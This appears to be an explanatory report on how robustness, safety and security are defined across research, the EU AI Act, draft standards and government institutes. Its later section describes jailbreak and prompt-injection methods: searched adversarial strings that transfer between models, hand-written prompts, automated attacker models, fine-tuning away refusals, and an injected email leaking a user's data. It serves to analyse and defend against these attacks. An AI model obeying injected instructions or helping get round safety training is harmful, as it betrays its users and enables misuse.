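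FAR AI's reasoning offers a possible defence of where NSF drew the line. FAR AI thinks that robustness matters for alignment, but says it has already received a great deal of research, with only modest progress. It preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper systems have exploitable faults. A funder with a limited budget might likewise leave a heavily researched subject to others.

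NSF announced awards of $10.9 million. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the money went to 11 projects, including work on safety-aware learning algorithms and new forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The call's second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

Many of the programme's researchers met in February 2025 at the University of Pennsylvania workshop that produced the report *Science of Safe AI*. Most of them came from control theory, formal methods or the study of machines controlled by software. The organisers also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models, and assigned one of the four discussion groups to attacks and defences. *Science of Safe AI* states that in machine learning safety is "often equated with robustness to input perturbations", and its examples include altered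 pictures, jailbreaks and voice impersonation.

Two years after NSF excluded adversaries, a workshop of its grant-holders treated them as a normal part of the subject. This suggests that the exclusion had little influence on how researchers outside the programme used the word. It doesn't mean that NSF had changed its mind, because the wider guest list may explain the difference, and the remark about perturbations describes a habit that the report goes on to criticise as too narrow.

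### What a broad definition gains and loses

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, place such changes in a longer history. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to spread to milder cases and to new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child, and now also covers single incidents and adults' behaviour at work. Fearnley and Habli start from a definition common in safety science, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI "safety" has spread to cover social injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms to mental wellbeing. They take no position on whether this is progress overall.

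They trace an expansion in which harms count as safety problems, whereas adding attackers changes which causes count. Their starting definition, unlike Rushby's account of unplanned mishaps, places no limit on causes. By that definition, a sticker that makes a car crash is a safety problem whoever put it there, but an altered photograph that gets the wrong label in a laboratory is one only if someone can connect the label to a risk of harm. Much perturbation research reports only the share of labels that stay correct. If "safety research" is too broad a name for it, the lack of a connection to harm is a better reason for saying so than the presence of an attacker.

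A broad definition clearly helps work on learned judges, because the methods for finding and repairing their errors come from research on adversarial examples. A safety team that regards this research as someone else's subject may overlook those methods. The 2016 agenda avoided that mistake only because it drew on work outside the scope it had set. A broad definition also suits systems whose failures have mixed causes, such as a car that injures its passengers after an attack on its camera.

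A broad definition makes "safety" less informative to a funder or buyer, just as "improved robustness" can mislead an engineer who needs a camera that works in fog. Fearnley and Habli cite a similar worry about concept creep in psychology, that using a word for mild cases makes severe ones seem less serious. A narrow definition is also a problem if nobody funds the work it leaves out. NSF's exclusion did limited damage to research on attacks because DARPA was already funding that research, but a smaller country or a private foundation may have no counterpart like DARPA.

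The greater danger may be that two groups use different definitions without noticing. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and assume this includes security. Policymakers who treat the two as separate could agree and write rules that don't cover attacks. A version of this disagreement had reached the US government by 2024, when members of an official advisory panel argued over the scope of the new AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some were uneasy about expanded definitions of safety, and others replied that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without them.

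## The European AI Act and technical standards: one perturbation under several official definitions

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires protection against both accidents and attacks, but covers them in separate paragraphs under different names. Both paragraphs apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that helps decide university admissions.

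Suppose a hospital uses a model to label chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "clear", and it labels the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia "clear". The cause could be a new scanner whose images look slightly different from those the model learned from, random electronic noise in the image, or a small change to the pixels that someone computed to make the model miss the disease. The harm to the patient is the same in all three cases, but official documents classify the failures differently and attach different duties to them.

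### The two paragraphs

The main provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Under paragraph 4, which covers robustness, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. Systems that keep learning after they reach the market must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

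Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their defences must address tampering with training data or pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, "model flaws", and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act calls such inputs adversarial examples or model evasion. Like OpenAI's 2017 definition, this wording depends on the purpose of whoever designed the input and doesn't limit the size of the change, so it covers a forged X-ray as well as an invisible alteration to a real one.

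Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, matched these paragraphs to machine-learning terms. Robustness in paragraph 4 corresponds to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which includes coping with noise and with a new X-ray machine. Cybersecurity in paragraph 5 corresponds to adversarial robustness. The Act thus sorts failures by cause. An engineer who has spent years on "adversarial robustness" can therefore help whoever handles cybersecurity much more than a colleague who must document compliance with the paragraph on robustness.

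Nolte and colleagues call their mapping a simple heuristic, partly because the Act never defines robustness, a new term in EU legislation. Earlier EU documents divided the subject differently. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds included resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and didn't mention cybersecurity. A 2020 Commission white paper still listed resilience to attack under robustness and accuracy. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act in 2021.

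The older usage survives in Recital 27, part of the explanatory text before the articles, where "technical robustness" includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but the EU's Court of Justice often relies on them to interpret a law, so a lawyer could cite the Act in support of either meaning.

### What depends on the label

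One paragraph requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while the other requires it only to be "resilient" to attacks, with defences appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty is somewhat stricter, perhaps because a provider (the company that supplies the system) has more control over faults than over attackers. That explanation fits a programming error better than the new scanner, which the hospital chose and the provider may not know about.

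The difference may turn out to be small. Other articles require providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, to balance the requirements against each other, and to keep the remaining risk acceptable. Balancing may be necessary because adversarial training can reduce accuracy on low-contrast pictures, as it did in the earlier tests on photographs. If X-ray classifiers behave the same way, adversarial training could help a provider comply with paragraph 5 but make it harder to comply with paragraph 4 when a hospital buys a lower-contrast scanner.

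Paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures, such as a rule that staff must recheck the classifier whenever the hospital changes its equipment. Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, although other EU laws on cybersecurity require both kinds of measure. This omission matters less than it might because the Act separately requires deployers, here the hospital, to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions.

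Whichever paragraph applies, the duty concerns the whole system, whereas machine-learning papers usually test a model alone. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. A fragile classifier might be acceptable in a system that rejects files from unfamiliar scanners and sends doubtful images to a radiologist. A good score on a public leaderboard would provide little evidence about the software that receives and resizes the X-rays.

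The provider also chooses how to measure accuracy, and researchers often measure robustness by how much accuracy a model loses when conditions change. A hypothetical test might contain 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia found, of 50 | Healthy patients cleared, of 950 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 45 | 900 | 94.5% |
| New scanner | 25 | 920 | 94.5% |

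After the change of scanner, the classifier misses half the sick patients instead of a tenth, but it still counts as perfectly robust when robustness is measured by overall accuracy. Nolte and colleagues warn of such "robustness hacking" and want standards and Commission guidelines to set out how providers should choose a measure.

### The older definition of cybersecurity

The EU already had a legal definition of cybersecurity when it adopted the AI Act. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines it as the activities needed to protect information systems, their users and other people from cyber threats. A cyber threat is any circumstance, event or action that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm those systems or people. The definition doesn't require intent, so read broadly it could even include the arrival of a new scanner that disrupts the classifier. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the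 AI Act splits this concept artificially, calling protection against unintended causes "robustness" and keeping "cybersecurity" for deliberate acts.

The two definitions conflict in Article 42(2) of the AI Act, which presumes that a high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. According to Nolte and colleagues, this suggests that the broad definition also applies to the AI Act, although Article 15 uses the narrow one.

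The presumption extends only to requirements that the certificate covers. A certificate based on checks of passwords and network connections would not show that a system resists crafted X-rays. Even if a certificate did cover accidental disruption, the presumption would apply only to cybersecurity, so the provider would have to demonstrate robustness under paragraph 4 separately, perhaps with the same test results. The conflict between definitions therefore seems more likely to cause duplicated work and misunderstandings than to leave a type of failure unregulated. For example, a hospital might reasonably assume that a cybersecurity certificate covers accidents, because the law behind the certificate does, and so not ask for evidence that the system works with its new scanner.

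### General-purpose models

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. It presumes that such a model has "systemic risk" if training it takes more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them against attacks and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Nolte and colleagues found no similar duty to make these models robust against noise or changes in their data. They suggest that the omission may come from the political negotiations, since the first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models.

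Suppose the hospital's program relies on one of these models to read X-rays. If the model fails on pictures from the new scanner, its provider has not breached Article 55. The company that built the model into a medical device must still satisfy Article 15, including the paragraph on robustness. But that company may be unable to retrain the model, in which case it would have to add checks elsewhere in the system or persuade the provider to help.

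The chapter also classifies problems by cause less strictly than Article 15 does. The recital explaining the cybersecurity duty refers to malicious use and attacks, but it also lists "accidental model leakage" as a danger, alongside theft and the circumvention of safety measures. Accidentally publishing a model is therefore a cybersecurity problem even without an attack.

Article 55 requires "adequate" protection and Article 15 an "appropriate" level. In English, "adequate" can suggest a bare minimum. Nolte and colleagues point out that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use one word for both, which makes it less likely that the difference is deliberate.

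### The draft cybersecurity standard

The Act's articles state goals, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing standards for the Act at the Commission's request. In May 2026 they circulated a version of their cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, for comment. In that version, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the statement of scope repeats the Act's phrase about inputs designed to cause a mistake. The list of definitions describes an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour.

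The draft therefore contains both the broad and the narrow sense of the term. The Act's definition depends on the designer's purpose, whatever the size of the change. The draft's definition requires a small change but no intent, so a little random noise that happened to change a model's output from "pneumonia" to "clear" would count as an adversarial example, while a forged X-ray might not. This probably makes little difference to the measures a provider must take, because the draft deals with adversarial attacks and "model evasion" together, and its definition of model evasion requires an attacker but sets no limit on the change. It could cause trouble in test reports, where two laboratories might count different things as adversarial examples and both cite the standard.

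In other respects, the draft follows practices that security researchers recommend. It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing tests and stating what the attacker is assumed to know, all of which belong in a threat model. It does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

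Nolte and colleagues also propose a test for whether a vulnerability is specific to AI, a distinction the Act requires but does not explain how to make. They ask whether the vulnerability would disappear if the AI model were replaced with rules written by a person. A stolen password for the hospital's picture archive would remain a problem, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. The crafted pixel change would probably stop working, which makes it specific to AI. The test is less clear when the replacement also has weaknesses. A rule that reports pneumonia whenever part of a lung is brighter than some threshold would also fail if someone slightly darkened the right pixels.

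### Attackers who are allowed to use the system

Many people with a reason to fool a high-risk system have permission to use it. A job applicant can hide text in a CV to get a higher ranking from recruitment software, and a student can tailor an essay to the features that an automatic marker scores highly. A radiologist could alter a patient's scan to support a false insurance claim. Whether paragraph 5 covers these people depends on the meaning of "unauthorised third parties".

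The employer invited people to submit CVs, so the applicant's access to the system was authorised, but nobody gave permission to manipulate the ranking. The applicant therefore falls within the phrase only if "unauthorised" describes what a person does with their access, rather than the access itself. The draft standard favours that reading. It borrows a definition of "attack" that includes attempts to "make unauthorized use of an asset", and it counts crafted instructions typed directly into a system as an attack. Nolte and colleagues likewise place jailbreaks, which usually come from a system's own users, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

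This reading is also more practical. Under the narrower one, a recruitment system open to the public could have almost no adversarial examples in the legal sense, however easily applicants fooled it. But the standard is only a draft, and courts will ultimately decide what the Act means.

The radiologist is a harder case, because an employee of the hospital is not obviously a third party. Nolte and colleagues interpret paragraph 4 as covering inadvertent failures, so a deliberate change by an insider could fall between the two paragraphs. A court might close the gap by reading "third party" broadly, or by relying on the wording in paragraph 4 about errors that arise from a system's interaction with people, which does not mention intent. Until then, the hospital's duty to follow the instructions for use would offer some protection.

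A smaller difficulty is how to classify curious users. Article 15 does not require malice, but the draft defines cybersecurity with a phrase from Recital 76 about "malicious third parties". Someone who fools the recruitment software to see whether it can be done is unauthorised on one reading of Article 15, but is not malicious in any ordinary sense.

The mapping onto research terms also works poorly when there is no attacker. Suppose the hospital installs a program that adjusts the contrast of each X-ray until the classifier is as confident as possible. Like the earlier bracket program, it may settle on an input that the model misjudges. A researcher would look for the fault with methods from adversarial robustness. But no third party has attacked anything and nobody designed the image to cause a mistake, so paragraph 4, which refers to interaction with "other systems", seems the better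 legal fit.

### The same X-ray in other documents

Standards bodies outside the AI Act have their own definitions. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. All three X-ray failures count as failures of robustness under that definition, because it does not distinguish between chance and intent. But no classifier could meet the definition if it were taken literally. Carlini and colleagues made the same objection to claims of robustness that set no limit on the attacker.

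A related international series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is more specific about testing. It has a draft part on statistical methods, which explore a wide range of possible inputs and can supplement other kinds of assessment. These methods are suited to testing for noise and variation between scanners, but random sampling could easily miss a crafted change.

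The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "robustness" in two ways. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) treats robustness as steady performance under a variety of circumstances and discusses it with validity and reliability. It mentions adversarial examples as a common security concern under another heading, "secure and resilient". NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2e2025, deals only with adversaries, includes a category for the misuse of generative models, and uses "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks. The new scanner is therefore clearly a robustness issue under the framework but outside the scope of the taxonomy.

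| Document | New scanner | Random noise | Pixel change crafted by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15, as Nolte and colleagues read it | Robustness | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
| AI Act, Article 55, if a general-purpose model with systemic risk reads the X-ray | No duty | No duty | Cybersecurity |
| EU Cybersecurity Act, read broadly | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
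| Draft cybersecurity standard from CEN and CENELEC | Outside its subject | An adversarial example if the change is small, but not an attack | An adversarial example and an attack |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness |
| NIST *AI Risk Management Framework* | Robustness | Robustness | A security concern, though the definition of robustness is wide enough to include it |
| NIST AI 100-2e2025 | Outside its subject | Outside its subject | An attack; withstanding it is robustness |

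"Safety" does not appear in the table, although a missed pneumonia endangers health. In the AI Act, protecting health and safety is one of the purposes of the high-risk rules, and robustness and cybersecurity are both means to it. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a German specification whose second part covers robustness, similarly treats robustness as a quality requirement and safe and transparent development and use as the aim.

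Other European documents use different headings. A catalogue for assessing AI applications from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, puts robustness under reliability and groups safety and security under one heading. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, uses security terms in EN 304 223, its baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems.

A hospital cannot learn much from a supplier's claim to meet "the robustness standard" unless it knows which document the supplier means. Tamponi and colleagues propose asking what must stay stable and under which changes. This question works whatever vocabulary the supplier uses, and they add that the answer depends on the use, the data and the model. A useful specification for the X-ray program might require it to find at least 90% of pneumonia cases on pictures from five named scanners, and would state separately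 how it should handle images that someone has altered.

### Standards that are not ready

The European Commission requested specifications on robustness and on cybersecurity as separate items, and the two have advanced at different speeds. The original request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to finish. They missed that date, and in October CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up the work. If a draft receives a positive result when national members and others comment on it, they can publish it without the usual final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. If they do this with the cybersecurity draft, an objection to its definition of an adversarial example might not be addressed until after publication.

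The cybersecurity draft entered its comment stage on 7 May 2026, and CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* record gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The robustness standard is further behind. Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework" was once meant to cover both robustness and accuracy. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency and did not include robustness among the major projects.

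DIN, the German standards body, began separate projects on accuracy and robustness on 4 August 2026, as Parts 4 and 5 of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The catalogue entry for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2027) still gives Part 2 its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency. A non-binding guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, also refers readers to Part 2 under that title.

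A published standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission does this only after checking that the text accurately reflects the Act. A provider who follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, but without that presumption.

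The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management, as the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). It helps providers with Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so it does not address Article 15. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) recorded a request for more openness about how the standards organisations work.

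Late standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new dates, which became law on 27 July 2026. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* confirms that the full high-risk rules apply directly to medical devices. These dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the robustness standard is unfinished. The chapter on general-purpose models, which includes a cybersecurity duty for the largest ones, has applied since August 2025, three years before any robustness duty will apply to an X-ray classifier. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

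Some classifiers may remain outside Article 15 for longer. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply will come under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital that buys a new scanner does not change the design of its classifier. If the provider redesigns the classifier to handle the new scanner's images, that might count as a significant change and bring the classifier under Article 15. If the provider does nothing, Article 15 would still not apply, though existing medical device law would.

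## Jailbreaks and prompt injection: safety training under deliberate attack

An attacker tries to make an X-ray classifier fail at its one task. With a large language model, an attacker often wants competent help with one of the many things the model can do that its developer would rather it didn't, such as explaining how to build a weapon.

To prevent this, developers train the model to refuse, first with examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is usually called safety training. People who get round it use some of the methods developed for adversarial examples, and computer scientists study those methods as security attacks. The same failed refusal can therefore appear as a fault in training in a safety paper and as a successful attack in a security paper.

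The training and the attack also have different aims. Developers collect a large set $R$ of prohibited requests and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ until it seldom answers them. If $h(\theta,x)$ is the probability that the model gives a forbidden answer to the prompt $x$, the training lowers an average:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\big[h(\theta,x)\big]$$

An attacker chooses the prompt, so a developer who wants to resist attacks has to lower $h$ for the worst prompt in $A$, the set of everything the attacker could write:

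$$\min_\theta\;\max_{x\in A}\;h(\theta,x)$$

For images, researchers could define $A$ as the set of all changes up to size $\epsilon$. A chatbot accepts almost any text, so $A$ has no such natural limit.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into material the model will read, so that the model acts for that person instead of its user or operator. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger.

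| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Usually the user | An outsider whose text the model reads |
| Whose wishes the attack overrides | The developer's or operator's | The user's or operator's |
| Who may suffer | People outside the conversation, if the answer helps someone harm them | Often the user |

The EU AI Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits the author of an email containing a prompt injection much better than a jailbreaker, who is usually a customer. The difference also affects the defence. A company can ban a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but the author of a malicious web page may not have an account. An on-screen warning could help the victim of an injection, but a jailbreaker would ignore it.

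Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The model therefore cannot reliably distinguish a document's contents from the user's instructions. They compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from an untrusted source as a command.

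*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the vulnerability.

The terminology is not settled. Vassilev and colleagues call the outsider's attack "indirect prompt injection", and use "direct prompt injection" when the user's own instructions override the operator's. In an American document, "prompt injection" without an adjective may therefore include jailbreaks. An attacker can also combine the two, using a jailbreaking technique to make the model obey an injected instruction.

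### From altered pixels to altered prompts

Some attackers find jailbreaks by following the gradient, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda image. They search for a string of text that makes the model likely to start its reply by agreeing to the request. Some of these strings work for many requests and on other models, so an attacker can find one using a model with public parameters and try it on a commercial model.

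People also write jailbreaks by hand. Some prompts exploit conflicts between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model understands but that rarely appeared in its safety training. Another method automates the process, using one language model to write the prompts and another to judge whether the target model's answers are harmful.

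A jailbreak is an adversarial example in the broad sense but fits the narrow sense less well. An attacker who adds a string to a refused request has changed an input that the model handled correctly, but researchers have no agreed measure of whether the change is small. The attacker also has no reason to keep it small, since nobody else needs to read the prompt. Of the attackers that Gilmer and colleagues described, a jailbreaker is most like the phone thief, who can submit any input.

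Real attackers are easier to find for jailbreaks and prompt injection than for invisible changes to pictures. Qi and colleagues report that people used a related kind of prompt to extract and leak the hidden instructions of many customised chatbots.

Someone who has the model's parameters can train it a little more, until it no longer refuses harmful requests. A defence that recognises adversarial prompts cannot stop this, because the attacker can then use ordinary prompts.

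### The bomb recipe

Researchers often demonstrate a jailbreak by getting a model to explain how to build a bomb. Critics reply that these explanations are naive and impractical, so the jailbreak creates no real danger and does not reduce safety.

Qi and colleagues answer that, from a security point of view, the model's trained refusal, its guardrail, is a critical property of the system. An attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure, regardless of how useful the recipe is.

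The two positions are compatible. If a burglar picks the lock of an empty safe, the owner loses nothing but would still want to know that the lock failed before putting money inside. Similarly, the critics are judging how much harm the model's output could do, while Qi and colleagues are judging whether its refusals hold. A paper that presents a useless recipe as proof of danger claims too much, but the same recipe is good evidence that the refusals are unreliable.

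The case for testing safety training early depends on whether future models could give attackers more dangerous help. Qi and colleagues expected the hazards to keep growing as models became more powerful. A year later Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months.

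Research that treats the guardrail as a security problem, separate from the harm it is meant to prevent, can lose touch with real threats, as much of the research on invisible changes did. That is less likely with jailbreaks because people do attack chatbots. But a test that counts every forbidden answer as a success measures only whether the guardrail can be bypassed. A government that wants to know whether a model would help a terrorist also needs an expert to judge whether the model's instructions would work.

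The security argument also applies to trivial restrictions. If a shop tells its customer-service chatbot to discuss only deliveries, a customer who tricks it into writing a poem has bypassed a restriction. That may be a security failure, but it would be odd to call it a safety failure. To decide which restrictions deserve serious protection, the shop still has to consider harm.

Whether someone bypassed a model's guardrails may affect a company's legal liability. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that a US company could be liable if it provided no guardrails and its model's failure led to harm. If the company followed best practice and a user got past the guardrails with an attack, the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. The law is unsettled, partly because the industry has no agreed best practice for stopping such attacks.

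### A refusal rate and a persistent attacker

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training can reduce accidental harm and still fail against attackers, so testers should test for each separately. They object to the way people sometimes cite jailbreaks as evidence that the training doesn't work at all. They compare safety training with the bypassed defence that Hendrycks and Dietterich found still useful against ordinary changes to pictures.

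Suppose two models each face 100 harmful requests. Model A refuses 99 of them when someone asks plainly, and Model B refuses 90. An attacker then rewords each refused request up to 100 times. Each rewording has a 5% chance of working on Model A and a 0.1% chance on Model B, and the attempts are independent.

Each of Model A's refusals has a $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, chance of surviving all 100 attempts, so the attacker gets answers to about 99 of the 100 requests. For Model B the chance is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, so about 81 of its 90 refusals hold.

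| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests refused | 99% | 90% |
| Requests still refused after the attack | about 1% | about 81% |
| Combined score, if 95% of the test is plain requests | 94% | 90% |
| Combined score, if half of the test is plain requests | 50% | 86% |

A single "safety score" would hide this difference, and the ranking would depend on the mix of requests in the test. Model A scores higher whenever plain requests make up more than about 90% of them.

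Which model is safer depends on who uses it and how much harm they do with its answers. Suppose 10,000 people make a plain harmful request and give up if refused, while another 100 persist. Model A would answer about 100 of the casual group and 99 of the persistent group, while Model B would answer about 1,000 and 19. If every answer does the same harm, Model A is much safer. Model B becomes safer if an answer to a persistent attacker does more than about 11 times as much harm as an answer to a casual user, which is plausible if persistence is a sign of serious intent.

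Real attackers can do better than this calculation suggests, because they share what they learn. Once someone publishes a wording that works on many requests, the next person may need only one attempt.

Qi and colleagues found that early red-teaming of language models, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, seldom used the attacks that security researchers would consider. They ask testers to state the threat model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that even then, a test may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could achieve, and its result may change when somebody invents a new attack. Model A's score on plain requests would probably stay accurate for longer than its score under attack.

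### Misuse as a separate category

Security engineers traditionally ask whether an attack damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak fits this scheme awkwardly, because the chatbot may stay online, reveal no private data and give a competent answer to the user's question. Qi and colleagues classify jailbreaks as attacks on integrity, arguing that they damage the integrity of the guardrail.

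Vassilev and colleagues add a category for attacks on generative models, "misuse enablement", which covers deliberate attempts to get round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The taxonomy's index uses the term "misuse violations" for these attacks. It lists direct prompting, which includes jailbreaks, under misuse, availability, integrity and privacy, because a user can have aims other than misuse, such as extracting the chatbot's hidden instructions. It lists indirect prompt injection only under the last three. An injected instruction might make the assistant spend its time on a pointless task, give a false summary or leak the user's email.

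The taxonomy mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback "for safety alignment" as one of the restrictions, which makes safety training something for security engineers to protect. The category doesn't specify which harm would follow, because the same techniques often defeat restrictions on quite different subjects. Vassilev and colleagues, like Qi and colleagues, focus on the safeguard rather than the harm it is meant to prevent.

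Model A's one failure on a plain request probably doesn't belong in the misuse category, since a user who asks and gets an answer hasn't bypassed any safeguard. A developer could miss that failure by tracking only misuse violations, and would miss the other 98 or so by testing only plain requests.

### What developers call these failures

In 2024 Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. None of the five concerned the security of AI. They concluded that such reports seldom discuss attacks systematically. The word count alone is weak evidence for this, because a developer can discuss attacks under the heading of safety.

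Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the company Lakera AI, distinguish safety from security in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. The framework covers agents, which are language models that plan and use tools such as email or a web browser. It defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and security more narrowly as protecting the system and its assets from adversaries. Its examples class prompt injection as a security failure and the dangerous action that the agent then takes as a safety harm.

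This resembles the causal chain from attack to injury that Qi and colleagues described, and it gives an engineer two places to intervene. But Ghosh and colleagues then say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, because failures of either can hurt users.

Their published dataset contains 10,796 recorded runs of an NVIDIA research assistant, divided into a "security" part and a "safety" part. Both parts consist mainly of attacks, with and without defences in place, and each also includes 200 harmless runs. The safety part concerns harmful content, so "safety" here refers to the kind of harm, not the absence of an attacker. Someone who downloaded that part to study accidents would find mostly deliberate attacks.

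In their survey of agents, Qi, Li and colleagues divide the subject differently, pairing safety with robustness and privacy with system security. They stress that an injection that might make a chatbot produce misleading text can do much more damage in an agent, which might run a program or send private data to a stranger.

For agents, a developer can limit the damage from attacks without making the model more robust. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the system on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output. For instance, the model that reads incoming email might have no permission to send any. An injected instruction to forward the user's messages would still fool the model, but the model could not send them. This makes the system more secure, but a score for the model alone would not show the improvement.

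### Two institutes change their names

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), "Both AI safety and security are in scope." The paper listed four early areas for testing: capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, including biased outputs, signs that people could lose control of advanced systems, and "system safety and security". The last area covered attempts to break a model's safeguards, so the institute did not have to decide whether a jailbreak was a safety problem or a security problem.

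On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government explained in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

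Kyle insisted in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". This is hard to accept in full, because the 2023 paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test. Staff may have done little of that work, but it was later removed from the published scope. In his letter to the committee, Kyle explained that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was nevertheless "deeply concerned".

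Research on jailbreaks fitted both of the institute's names, and the new name did not limit its work to attackers. In his letter, Kyle also warned of risks from "the models themselves", separate from malicious misuse. The institute's first grant fund, which the UK government announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered up to £200,000 for research that included keeping highly capable systems under human oversight and control. Amodei and colleagues would have called much of that accident research. "Security" in the institute's name therefore seems to refer more to how serious a danger is and whether it threatens the country than to whether somebody intends it.

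The American institute kept its old name a little longer. The title page of the March 2025 NIST taxonomy lists one contributor from the "U.S. AI Safety Institute" and another from the "U.K. AI Security Institute". On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". Lutnick's stated reason was that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed for too long under the pretext of national security, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

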